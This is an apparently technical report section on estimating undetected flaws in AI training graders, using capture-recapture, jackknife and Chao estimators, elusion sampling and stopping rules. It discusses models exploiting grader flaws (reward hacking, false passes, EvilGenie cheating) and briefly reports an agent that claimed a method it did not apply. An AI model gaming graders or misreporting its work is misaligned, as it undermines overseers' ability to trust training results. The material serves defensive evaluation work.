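Briand and colleagues point out that even Mth doesn't account for reviewers who specialize, since it assumes that a good reviewer is better at finding every kind of flaw. Suppose that in the example with 18 shared flaws, A is better at finding false passes and B at finding false fails. A finds 30 false passes and B finds 12, with 10 in common, which gives an estimate of 36. A finds 12 false fails and B finds 24, with 8 in common, which also gives 36. The estimated total is then 72 instead of 84, and the estimated number missed is 12 instead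 of 24. A developer with enough findings should therefore estimate false passes and false fails separately.

Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* similarly restricts the method to one known class of bug at a time. Nobody could have estimated how many flaws were open to a certain type of web attack before someone invented that attack. Likewise, two reviewers will miss a way to cheat that neither has thought of.

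### The jackknife and Chao's estimator

With more reviewers, the developer can count how many flaws one person found, how many two people found, and so on. Many flaws that only one person found suggest that there are others no one found.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018) give a small example in *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting*. In crowdtesting, companies pay many people online to test an app. The researchers group the incoming reports into batches and treat each batch as one capture. In the table below, each batch can stand for a reviewer, and a 1 means that the reviewer found the flaw.

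| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
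| Reviewer 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Times found | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The six reviewers found *D* = 12 different flaws. Of these, *f*₁ = 7 were found exactly once and *f*₂ = 2 exactly twice.

The *jackknife*, which Burnham and Overton developed for model Mh, asks how many flaws would have gone unfound with one reviewer fewer. Leaving out a reviewer loses only the flaws that nobody else found. On average over the *t* = 6 reviewers, that is *f*₁/*t*, or 7/6 of a flaw, so five reviewers would have found 10.83. The first-order jackknife assumes that the number still missing shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. In that case *t* times the count from *t* reviewers, minus *t* − 1 times the count from *t* − 1 reviewers, equals the true total:

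*tD* − (*t* − 1)(*D* − *f*₁/*t*) = *D* + *f*₁(*t* − 1)/*t* = 12 + 7 × 5/6 = 17.8

*More for less* (2019) gives the derivation in more detail. The first-order formula adds at most *f*₁ flaws, here 7, however many are missing. Higher-order formulas also use the numbers of flaws found twice, three times and so on, and Burnham and Overton devised a test for choosing the order.

Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, started from the case in which most animals are caught only once or twice. Suppose every flaw has a small chance with each of many reviewers, and reviewers find each one λ times on average. The standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) then gives *f*₁ = λ*f*₀ and *f*₂ = λ²*f*₀/2, where *f*₀ is the number of flaws nobody found. Eliminating λ gives *f*₀ = *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). When some flaws are harder than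 others, *f*₀ can only be larger than this, as Chao showed from a general result about averages called Jensen's inequality. The estimate is therefore a lower bound:

*D* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) = 12 + 49/4 = 24.25

It implies about 12 missed flaws, twice as many as the jackknife. With Chao's variance formula, an interval like the one above runs from 14 to 80 total flaws, so the 12 flaws found are far too few for a useful estimate. Wang and colleagues' own worked estimate, using model Mth, is 24.

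Chao tried both methods on 14 sets of samples of Edinburgh's 420 taxis. Every jackknife estimate was too low, while estimates from Chao's method ranged from 253 to 691.

Chao's method generally needs at least five samples and low detection rates. With six reviewers per task, the developer's 300 reviews would cover only 50 tasks, and the reviewers' detection rates would probably be higher than the method assumes. If many flaws turn up three or more times, Chao advises treating the result only as a lower bound. The developer should keep the full table of who found what, because Chapman's formula requires knowing which reviewer made each finding, although the jackknife and Chao's formula need only the bottom row.

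### Counting flawed tasks or distinct flaws

The example of A and B assumed one flaw per task, but two reviewers may call the same task flawed for different reasons. A might notice that the grader accepts duplicate payment requests, while B notices that it rejects a valid way to split the bill. This is a match if the developer counts flawed tasks, but not if it counts individual flaws.

Suppose A and B reported different flaws in 6 of the 28 tasks that both called flawed, and each reviewer reported one flaw per task. Counting tasks still gives an estimate of about 54 flawed tasks, with 4 missed. Counting flaws gives 56 different flaws, 22 of them found by both reviewers, and a Chapman estimate of 68 flaws, with 12 missed. The two estimates are compatible because many of the 12 missed flaws may be in tasks that the reviewers already know to be flawed.

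Whether to count flawed tasks or individual flaws depends on what the developer will do with the flawed tasks. If it drops them, it should count tasks, because a second flaw in the same task makes no difference. If it repairs them, it should count flaws, because a task with only one of its two flaws repaired would go back into training still flawed.

Task families complicate the count because their tasks can share a defect. Suppose 10 of the 28 shared findings are one defect in grader code that ten tasks use. A reviewer who notices it in one task will look for it in the other nine, so the ten matches are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If the developer counts the defect once, A has 33 findings, B has 27 and they share 19. Chapman's estimate is then 46.6 flaws, of which the reviewers found 41, and the estimated share of flaws missed rises from 7 to 12 percent. Even when counted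 once, the defect is easier to find than the others because each reviewer had ten chances to see it, which is another reason to expect flaws to differ in difficulty.

### What wrong matches do to the estimate

Whatever the unit, mistakes in matching findings matter more than they would in an ordinary count, because they change the overlap that the estimate depends on. In the original example, four mistakes out of 28 matches would have these effects:

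| Matching | Shared flaws | Different flaws found | Chapman's estimate | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28 | 50 | 53.9 | 3.9 |
| Four true matches overlooked | 24 | 54 | 62.6 | 8.6 |
| Four false matches added | 32 | 46 | 47.2 | 1.2 |

Overlooking a match between two reviewers' findings makes the estimated number of flaws too high, just as missing the tag on a recaptured fish makes the estimated number of fish in a lake too high.

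Small tables are even more sensitive. If flaws 6 and 12 in the six-reviewer example were actually the same flaw, there would be 11 flaws, five found once and three found twice. Chao's estimate would fall from 24 to 15, and the jackknife's from 18 to 15.

In the experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, inspectors at NASA read requirements documents in which one defect could show up in several places. Two people merged the inspectors' lists before the defects were counted. With graders, the developer can often run code to check whether two findings are the same flaw. If findings count as the same whenever one change would fix both, the developer can repair the flaw that B reported and rerun A's counterexample. If the grader now scores it correctly, A and B probably found the same flaw, unless the repair was so broad that it fixed two. If some matches remain doubtful, the developer can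 calculate the estimate with and without them and report the range.

False alarms also distort the estimate. If 4 of the 14 flaws that only A reported were not real, removing them would lower Chapman's estimate from 53.9 to 48.8. The developer should confirm findings before counting them. It should also wait until both reviewers have finished before repairing anything, since B cannot find a flaw that has already been fixed.

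### Two automatic classifiers on 2,000 items

The two searches can both be automated. Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, wanted to know how many listings on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, concerned African or Latin American countries. One program searched for keywords, and another classified each listing by its meaning. In a random sample of 2,000 listings, the first flagged 49 and the second 56, with 30 in common.

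The classifiers had found 75 different listings. Chapman's formula gives

50 × 57 / 31 − 1 = 90.9

so about 16 were missing from both lists. Adegbenro gives a symmetric interval of 77.7 to 104.2 for the total. The interval that applies only to the missed listings would be about 82 to 110. Because the sample was random, Adegbenro could also extend the result to the whole site and estimate that about 4.5 percent of its listings concerned these regions.

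The individual misses were more useful than the total. The keyword program had missed a listing about Venezuela because an earlier filter dropped listings that referred to a country only by naming its leader. This matched an error Adegbenro had already found, and the comparison turned up no other problem of similar importance.

A developer could apply the same method to two AI judges run on all 5,000 tasks, which would extend the estimate to tasks that no person has opened. People would first have to confirm the flags, because false alarms raised by only one judge would inflate the estimate. The judges may also miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. Adegbenro warns that the two classifiers were positively correlated, so 16 is probably an underestimate of the number of missing listings.

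## How far overlap estimates can be trusted

An overlap estimate tends to be too low when some flaws are harder to find than others, and too high when reviewers specialise. Software researchers have measured these errors by comparing estimates with known numbers of defects.

### Easy flaws and hard flaws

Suppose a set of tasks contains 100 flaws. Each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. If two reviewers work independently, the average result is:

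| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both find | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| Neither finds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 flaws. The reviewers found 59 different flaws, so by this estimate they missed only about 2, but they missed 41 of the 100. Giving them more tasks of the same kind does not correct the underestimate. With 1,000 flaws, the estimate would be about 610.

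The size of the error depends on how much flaws differ in difficulty. Let *p* be the chance that a reviewer finds a particular flaw, and *N* the number of flaws. Each reviewer finds *N* × (mean of *p*) flaws, and both find *N* × (mean of *p*²), so on average the estimate is roughly

*N* × (mean of *p*)² / (mean of *p*²) = *N* / (1 + CV²)

The *coefficient of variation* (CV) is the standard deviation of *p* divided by its mean. Here it is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which gives 100 / 1.64 = 61.

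Adding reviewers reduces the error. Four reviewers with the same abilities would find about 67 of the 100 flaws, including 14.8 found by only one reviewer and 4.9 found by exactly two. From these counts, the first-order jackknife gives an estimate of 78 flaws and Chao's formula gives 90. Both are still below 100, but much closer to it than 61.

### Reviewers who look for different things

Now suppose that 50 of the 100 flaws cause false passes and 50 cause false fails. Reviewer A finds 90 percent of the false-pass flaws and 10 percent of the false-fail flaws, while B does the reverse. Each still finds 50 flaws, but they have only 9 in common. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 9, or about 278, which implies that they missed 187 flaws instead of the actual 9.

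These specialists found 91 flaws between them, while the two similar reviewers found 59. A developer that wants to find as many flaws as possible should choose reviewers with different strengths, even though this makes the overall estimate inaccurate. It can still make a separate estimate for each kind of flaw. For the false-pass flaws, A finds 45, B finds 5 and they share 4.5 on average, which gives the correct total of 50. But with such a small overlap, the estimate from any one review could be far off.

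The estimate is generally too low if the flaws that A finds easily also tend to be easy for B, and too high if they tend to be hard for B. Both patterns can be present at once, and a reader cannot tell from the two lists of findings which is stronger. The estimate is about right if at least one search has the same chance of finding every flaw, even if the other search's chances vary from flaw to flaw.

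Reviewers who talk to each other also report more of the same findings than they otherwise would. Briand and colleagues mention a model by Ebrahimi that allows for both collaboration and specialisation, but they did not test it.

### When one reviewer finds nothing

Chapman's formula always produces a number, even from data that contain almost no information. If reviewer A finds no flaws, the overlap must be zero, and the estimated total is

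(0 + 1)(*n*B + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = *n*B

This is the number that B found, so B appears to have missed nothing. The result also looks certain, because the variance formula has the number of flaws that only A found as a factor and therefore gives zero.

*Context Engineering* (Calboreanu, 2026) reports a case like this, in which AI tools wrote a paper in stages. The stage that wrote the draft caught none of its defects, a separate audit found 12, and the estimated total was 12. Later audits of revised versions found overstated claims of novelty, missing sources and inconsistent rules. The revisions may have introduced some of these problems, but the first audit probably missed others.

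A found none of the 12 flaws B found, so A probably finds fewer than 22 percent of such flaws. The developer can't use this result to estimate how many B finds. Simulations in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) confirm that Chapman's formula also underestimates the total when the overlap is small but not zero. If two reviewers share only a few findings, the developer should report the counts without estimating the total.

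### Tests against known numbers of defects

Briand and colleagues tested six estimators on data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals, each working alone, searched requirements documents for defects. Two documents described software for satellite ground stations, and two were teaching examples about a cash machine and a parking garage. The experimenters had put known defects back into the documents, so they knew the total. They revised the documents between experiments, which gave eight versions with 15 to 29 defects each.

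Six to eight people had read each version. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size from these readers (six readers make 15 pairs, for example) and compared each team's estimate with the true number. For small teams, the median errors were:

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| M0 (all defects and inspectors alike) | −36% | −28% |
| Mt (inspectors differ in skill) | −45% | −34% |
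| Mh, jackknife (defects differ in difficulty) | −52% | −28% |

An error of −45 percent means a document with 29 defects seems to contain 16. The jackknife did worst with two inspectors, probably because its first-order version can then add only half the number of defects that exactly one inspector found, which is too few when both inspectors miss most of the defects.

Chao's estimators had smaller median errors but sometimes produced totals that were far too high. With three inspectors, the worst estimate was 15 times the true number. Chao's estimator for model Mh also produced no estimate in about 13 percent of cases with fewer than four inspectors, because it requires at least one defect that exactly two inspectors found.

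With four or more inspectors, models that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error between 5 and 16 percent. Briand and colleagues therefore recommend using at least four inspectors and the jackknife estimator. Allowing for differences in inspectors' skill improved the estimates little, perhaps because all the inspectors were experienced. Documents with more defects produced fewer extreme estimates, but the median error hardly improved beyond about 12 defects.

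These errors may understate the problem for graders. The true counts included only defects that people already knew about, and a developer's tasks probably differ in difficulty more than the parts of one document do. Using four reviewers per task would also limit the developer's 300 remaining reviews to 75 tasks, instead of 150 with two reviewers each.

### Attempts to correct the estimates

A developer whose past estimates were typically 50 percent too low could double the next one to compensate. Briand and colleagues tested this kind of correction on each of the eight documents, using the other seven to calculate it. The typical error shrank, but estimates for individual documents were still poor. The correction made estimates that had been nearly right far too high, and the worst underestimates stayed too low. With two inspectors, scaling up the jackknife estimate also multiplied its variance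 by 3.7.

Another approach estimates easy and hard defects separately. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, using a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar errors. They first split the errors by whether more or less than 40 percent of the readers had found them. According to Briand and colleagues, this raised the estimate, but it was still too low. A different split put errors that only one reader had found in their own group, and the estimate came out too high. That group has no overlap to calculate from, so its estimate has to rely on experience from earlier inspections.

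*An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998) used past results to set this correction for C programs, and it worked significantly better than model Mt alone. In this experiment, Mt consistently overestimated the number of defects, which the researchers attributed to the inspectors having found nearly all of them. A developer reviewing its first set of tasks has no past results to set the correction with.

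Researchers also disagree about which estimator is best. By 2004, most software studies comparing estimators recommended the jackknife, but there were few reports of its use in ordinary projects. An earlier simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta, which Briand and colleagues cite, favoured Mt and found that the jackknife's estimates could be much too high. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* instead recommends estimators based on sample coverage, which use the findings to estimate how much of the total the inspectors have already covered.

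An easier check is to ask reviewers what share of the flaws they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero. Individual guesses can be far off in either direction, so they can supplement the overlap estimate but not replace it.

### Deciding whether to review again

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of an organisation that wants inspectors to find at least 57 percent of the defects in a document. The inspectors find 20 of the 30 defects, or 67 percent. If the total is estimated at 24, they seem to have found 83 percent, but the document passes either way.

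The study simulated two-person inspections of a document with 30 defects. Its 48 settings combined four mixes of easy and hard defects, two sizes of gap between easy and hard, and six pairs of inspectors. Each setting was run 1,000 times to check whether the overlap estimate led to the right decision about a second inspection. The target share of defects found was either 57 percent, the average for code inspections in an earlier literature review, or 70 percent.

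Chapman's formula was the best of the six estimators they tried. Four of the settings show how much its performance varied:

| Defects and inspectors | Average share found | Median error of estimate | Right decision, 57% target | Right decision, 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defects easy, both inspectors strong | 92% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-third of defects slightly harder, both strong | 67% | −10% | 74% | 47% |
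| Two-thirds of defects very hard, both strong | 41% | −53% | 2% | 6% |
| All defects fairly easy, both inspectors weak | 33% | −33% | 62% | 84% |

Hard defects have their worst effect in the third row. The coefficient of variation is 1.03, so the earlier formula predicts an estimate of 30 / 2.06, or about 15 defects. The inspectors find 12 on average, so they seem to have found more than 80 percent when they have found only 41 percent. If they followed the rule, they would almost always stop too early.

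El-Emam and Laitenberger conclude that Chapman's formula is a reasonable choice for two inspectors, while Briand and colleagues consider no estimator accurate enough for such small teams. They disagree partly about what to compare the formula with. With the 57 percent target, using the formula was better than never inspecting again in 39 of the 48 settings. But in many of those settings the inspectors found so few defects that another inspection was nearly always right. In the last row of the table, always inspecting again would have been right 99.9 percent of the time, and the formula 62 percent. El-Emam and Laitenberger also note that the formula's accuracy was often below 70 percent.

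A low estimate of missed flaws from two reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they have found enough. A high estimate is a better reason to keep reviewing, provided the reviewers did not specialise.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) considers AI agents that screen a collection and a person who judges only the items the agents select. It examines what could be learned about missed items, even with unlimited data. In the paper's example, an imaginary conference receives 1,000 submissions. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 papers, and human experts accept 120 of them. The organisers want to know how many of the other 800 the experts would have accepted.

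*Agreement* among the AI reviewers cannot answer this. Suppose all of them see papers in the same way, so that certain good and bad papers look identical to every reviewer. No method of combining their votes can separate those papers. If 1,000 training tasks all looked alike to a group of models and 200 were flawed, any rule for combining the models' verdicts would be wrong about at least 200 on average. In general, if η is the share of flawed tasks among those that look a certain way, the error rate is at least

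average of min(η, 1 − η)

Adding more models does not lower this limit if they all assess the tasks in the same way. The models would agree just as much if 800 of the tasks were flawed instead of 200, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Some statistical methods estimate each rater's error rate from agreement alone, but they must assume that the quality the raters respond to is the one that matters.

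*Acceptance* is the experts' verdict on the 200 nominated papers. They found 60 percent of these acceptable, but they did not judge the other 800 papers, any number of which might also be acceptable. *Recall*, the share of all acceptable papers that the reviewers nominated, could therefore be anywhere from 13 percent (120 / 920) to 100 percent.

*Overlap* can narrow this range, but only from above. Each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30 of the 120 accepted papers. Each pair shared 6 that the third reviewer had not nominated, and all three nominated the remaining 12. Leaving out every paper that reviewer 3 nominated, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30 and both found 6. Chang and Zhang then assume *positive dependence*: among the acceptable papers that reviewer 3 missed, a nomination by reviewer 1 makes one by reviewer 2 no less likely. This is the same as assuming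 that

missed by all × found by both ≥ found only by 1 × found only by 2

So the reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, and recall is at most 120 / 270, or 44 percent. This is the same calculation as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, but it gives a minimum instead of a best guess.

Other comparisons give different minimums. Comparing reviewer 1 with reviewers 2 and 3 as a group gives 30 × 66 / 24, or about 83 missed papers. The largest minimum would be the most informative if the data were unlimited, but with small counts, choosing it tends to exaggerate the number missed because chance affects each result.

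The assumption holds if papers differ only in how easy they are to find, every reviewer is more likely to find the easier ones, and the reviewers otherwise work independently. The example with 50 easy and 50 hard flaws fits this description. The calculated minimum of 2 missed flaws is correct but not very useful, because the reviewers missed 41. The example with specialists violates the assumption, and its calculated minimum of 187 is wrong because they missed only 9. Chang and Zhang recommend calculating the minimum separately within each speciality.

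Even with positive dependence, overlap cannot show that the reviewers missed only a few papers. All three might be unable to detect some acceptable papers, so recall in the example could still be as low as 13 percent.

A random *audit* of the 800 papers that nobody nominated does not require any assumption about the reviewers. Experts judge a random sample, and the share they accept gives an estimate for all 800. To estimate missed papers as a share of the whole collection within a margin ε, with a chance δ of being further off, a sample of this size is enough:

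*n* = (1 − *a*)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *a* is the share of papers that the reviewers nominated. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a sample size of 473 papers, but an exact calculation shows that 192 are enough. The required sample size does not depend on the number of AI reviewers.

### Another reviewer or a random audit

With money for 200 more expert judgments, the imaginary conference could either check nominations from a fourth AI reviewer or audit 192 of the unnominated papers. The first three reviewers found 90 acceptable papers that only one of them nominated, an average of 90 / 3 = 30 each. If all four reviewers are interchangeable, the fourth will add at most 30 more on average. The audit would measure the number of acceptable papers missed to within 50. If at least 150 are missing, it would also find at least 36 of them on average.

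The audit therefore finds more papers here, and it measures what the reviewers missed. The fourth reviewer might be cheaper, though, because experts would judge only its new nominations. A different kind of AI reviewer could also add more than 30, since the limit applies only to interchangeable reviewers.

The same calculation works for flaws. In the earlier example with six reviewers and 12 flaws, seven flaws were each found by only one reviewer. A seventh reviewer of the same kind would add at most 7 / 6, or about 1.2 flaws, on average, but Chao's formula gave an estimate of 12 missed flaws. Many flaws can remain even when another similar reviewer is unlikely to find them.

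For the developer's 5,000 tasks, suppose AI reviewers flag the 500 high-risk tasks and about 200 of those are flawed. Based on the confirmed flaws alone, recall could be anywhere from 4 to 100 percent. The first random sample gave an estimate of about 80 to 490 flawed tasks outside this group, which narrows recall to between 29 and 71 percent. This range requires no assumption about how the AI reviewers' errors are related.

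This range still leaves out flaws that the human reviewers overlook, because Chang and Zhang count an item as relevant only if the reviewer would accept it.

### When the reviewers are models

Running five models on every task costs much less than hiring five reviewers, but the models' errors may be more alike. Chang and Zhang cite Kim and colleagues (2025) for the finding that agents built on similar models tend to make errors together. If there are 150 flaws, and two models cannot detect the same 50 but each independently finds 90 percent of the other 100, each finds 90 and they share 81. The overlap estimate is then 100 flaws in total. Together the models have found 99, so they seem to have missed 1 flaw when they have missed 51.

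Models can also miss the same flaws because they lack the same information. In Dong and colleagues' audit, both AI labellers missed the same flaws because they had no screenshots. In *EvilGenie*, many judges missed cheating on the same problem. Neither experiment measured how much such shared errors would distort an overlap estimate.

Even a single model can find some kinds of defect much more easily than others. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reviewed medical manuscripts with 27 planted defects. It found 11 of them:

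| Kind of defect | Planted | Model found |
|---|---|---|
| Style conventions | 9 | 1 |
| Generated code | 5 | 1 |
| Citations | 3 | 1 |
| Patient group or numbers | 2 | 1 |
| Name of reporting standard | 6 | 5 |
| Scope of the study | 1 | 1 |
| Missing material | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a second model had the same success rate for each kind of defect, and its errors were otherwise independent. It would also find 11 defects on average, and both models would find about 7.3 of the same ones. The estimate would be 11 × 11 / 7.3, or about 17 defects instead of 27. The rates for the smaller groups are unreliable, but the example shows that the estimate can be badly wrong even if the models' errors are independent within each kind of defect.

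Conventional programs that checked for the same kinds of defect found all 27. Comparing their results with the model's would give the right total, 27 × 11 / 11 = 27, because the programs found every kind equally well. For the same reason, a program that tries known tricks on every grader could be a useful second search for training tasks. But it would have to be equally good at finding every flaw in the class the developer wants to count, and the estimate would not cover tricks unknown to the people who wrote the program.

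A developer can check for shared errors by running two models on tasks with planted or previously confirmed flaws. Suppose each model finds 24 of 40 flaws. If their errors are independent, about 6 flaws should be missed by both models. If 12 are missed by both, the errors are strongly related. Both models would then have found 20 of the same flaws, and the overlap estimate would be 24 × 24 / 20, or about 29 flaws instead of 40. Using this result to scale up later estimates would be risky, because new tasks may contain a different mix of easy and hard flaws.

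Overlap between models can still help reveal what one of them misses, as it did for Adegbenro's keyword search. A developer could read the flaws that only one model found and look for a pattern. If the other model repeatedly misses that a grader doesn't check the number of records, a person can search for other graders without that check.

### Use on training graders

No published trial has tested capture-recapture on graders used in training. The closest example, *Apodex Discovery* (2026), makes the method part of a task instead of using it to check one. An AI agent has to estimate from small samples how many useful documents a group of sources contains, and its instructions tell it to use capture-recapture because different sources often hold copies of the same document.

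In its first attempt, the agent named the method but simply scaled up the results of a small sample. An automated critic that read the record of its work noticed this and marked it down. For one source, the agent had claimed a total of 100 documents. A later calculation used 391 different documents, of which 336 had appeared once and 51 twice. Chao's formula then gave

391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498

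The example shows why a report should include the counts behind an estimate as well as the method's name, but it does not show how accurate the method is for graders.

A developer could measure that accuracy by copying Briand and colleagues' design. Six people could independently review the same 20 tasks, with flaws the developer has planted or already confirmed. The six reviewers can be grouped into 15 pairs and 15 teams of four, and the developer could compare the estimate from each group's findings with the number of known flaws. This would take 120 reviews, or 40 percent of the developer's remaining reviews, so it makes sense only if the developer will use the result for many sets of tasks. If six models did the reviews instead, the developer could repeat the test for every new set.

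## Deciding when to stop reviewing

When the developer considers stopping, most of its tasks are still unreviewed. Checking a random sample of them can show that few flaws remain, something agreement between reviewers can't do. Lawyers already use such samples when searching large document collections. Training adds a difficulty because the model changes after the audit ends and may start to exploit flaws it used to ignore.

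### Sampling what the search left behind

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant email it holds, which it usually finds by running search terms and reading the matches. The law firm Sidley defines the *null set* as the documents that no search term matched and those that reviewers read and judged irrelevant. An *elusion sample* is a random sample from the null set, and *elusion* is the share of the null set that is actually relevant.

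In the patent case Deal Genius v. O2COOL, one side sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That is an elusion of 0.08 percent, but the Wilson interval of 0.02 to 0.30 percent corresponds to about 135 to 1,800 missed documents. In another case, described in Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, the court treated the sample as a possible reason to search further. The side that ran the test would hand over any relevant documents it found, and the other side could then ask for more.

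Suppose the developer has used its 400 reviews on 400 different tasks and repaired every flaw it confirmed, including copies of those flaws in unopened tasks. It then reviews 150 more tasks, drawn at random from the 4,600 unopened ones, and finds 3 flawed. The estimated elusion, or share of unopened tasks that are flawed, is 2 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 0.7 to 5.7 percent, or roughly 30 to 260 tasks. If reviewers detect only 60 percent of flawed tasks, the estimate rises to 3.3 percent and the range to about 50 to 440 tasks.

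A low elusion rate can also make the search look more complete than it was. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that reviewing only an elusion sample can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. Suppose the developer confirmed 90 flawed tasks in its 400 reviews, repaired copies of their flaws in 130 unopened tasks, and estimates that 92 flawed tasks remain. It appears to have dealt with 220 of 312 flawed tasks, or 71 percent. But if reviewers detect only 60 percent of flawed tasks, they missed another 60 among those they opened, and about 153 unopened tasks are still flawed. The developer has dealt with only 220 of 433, or 51 percent. Second reviews of randomly chosen cleared tasks would reveal part of this gap.

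The sample sizes lawyers use in document review don't transfer well to reviewing tasks and graders. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. That sample is large enough to give this margin even if the rate being estimated is 50 percent. If elusion, the share of unreviewed items that are relevant, is near 2 percent, about 190 reviews give the same margin.

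### Why the first good sample is misleading

A common practice in document review is *accept on zero*. The team draws a sample from the unreviewed documents and stops if none is relevant. Otherwise, it uses the sample to improve its search, continues reviewing, and later draws another sample. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that a team using this rule tends to stop when a sample happens to make the collection look better than it is.

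Suppose 4 percent of unopened tasks are flawed and the developer reviews a random sample of 75. The chance of finding no flaws is 0.96⁷⁵, or 4.7 percent, so a single clean sample is fair evidence of a rate below 4 percent. But if the developer draws up to four such samples and stops at the first clean one, the chance of stopping despite the 4 percent rate rises to 17 percent. A developer that then reports 95 percent confidence overstates its evidence. Repairing the few flaws found in each failed sample hardly changes the 17 percent figure.

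The same bias affects a team that tracks its progress against a hidden sample. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, a team wants to find half of all relevant documents. It sets aside ten relevant documents at random and stops when its search has found five of them. The ten documents divide the search into eleven stretches of equal average length, and the fifth document comes at the end of the fifth stretch, so on average the team has found only 5/11, or 45 percent, of the relevant documents when it stops.

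Their remedy is to fix a stricter stopping point in advance. To be 95 percent confident of finding 80 percent, a team with 30 hidden documents should stop at the 28th, not the 24th. The developer could do the same with the 8 flawed tasks from its first random sample if it leaves them in place and doesn't tell the people running the later search which tasks they are. If the search finds all eight, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it finds at least 69 percent of flawed tasks, because a search that finds 69 percent has only about a 5 percent chance of finding all eight (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). To claim 80 percent with the same confidence, the developer would need at least 14 hidden tasks. Using the minimum can require much more review, because the search must continue until it finds the last one. In one of Lewis and colleagues' tests, the worst-case review effort with 14 hidden documents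 was 14 times that with 30.

### Checking after every review

A developer that wants to look at the results after every review needs a method that is valid whenever it stops. One such method works like a series of bets against the claim that the flaw rate is at least *u*. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each review by

1 + λ(*u* − result)

where the result is 1 for a flawed task and 0 for a sound one. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is *u* or higher, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check as often as it likes and stop with 95 percent confidence when the stake reaches 20.

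When the test is set to rule out a flaw rate of 4 percent with λ = 0.5, the stake grows by 2 percent after each sound task and falls by 48 percent after each flawed one. It reaches the threshold of 20 after 152 reviews without a flaw, and each flaw adds about 33 reviews. With λ = 1, 77 clean reviews are enough, but each flaw adds about 82. If the true rate is 2 percent, the test with λ = 0.5 takes about 470 reviews on average. A fixed-size sample would need about 370 reviews for its Wilson interval to exclude 4 percent, assuming 2 percent of the sampled tasks were flawed.

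Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of an agent's success rate to measure how repeated checking affects an ordinary confidence interval. They recalculated the interval after each of 3,000 attempts. The usual 95 percent interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5 percent of the audits, compared with 99.5 percent for a betting method. The betting intervals were wider on average, and they are valid only if tasks are drawn independently and the model doesn't change.

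### The chance of a new kind of flaw

An elusion sample estimates how many unopened tasks are flawed, but not whether the flaws are of kinds the developer already knows. For that it can use the *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose reviewers read 400 rewarded rollouts drawn at random and find 48 false passes. Of these, 21 exploit a missing count check, 14 a loose text match and 9 a predictable test input. The other four are each of a different kind. Dividing these four by the 400 rollouts gives an estimate that about 1 percent of rewarded rollouts contain a kind of false pass that nobody has seen. In a training run with 20,000 rewarded rollouts, that would be about 200.

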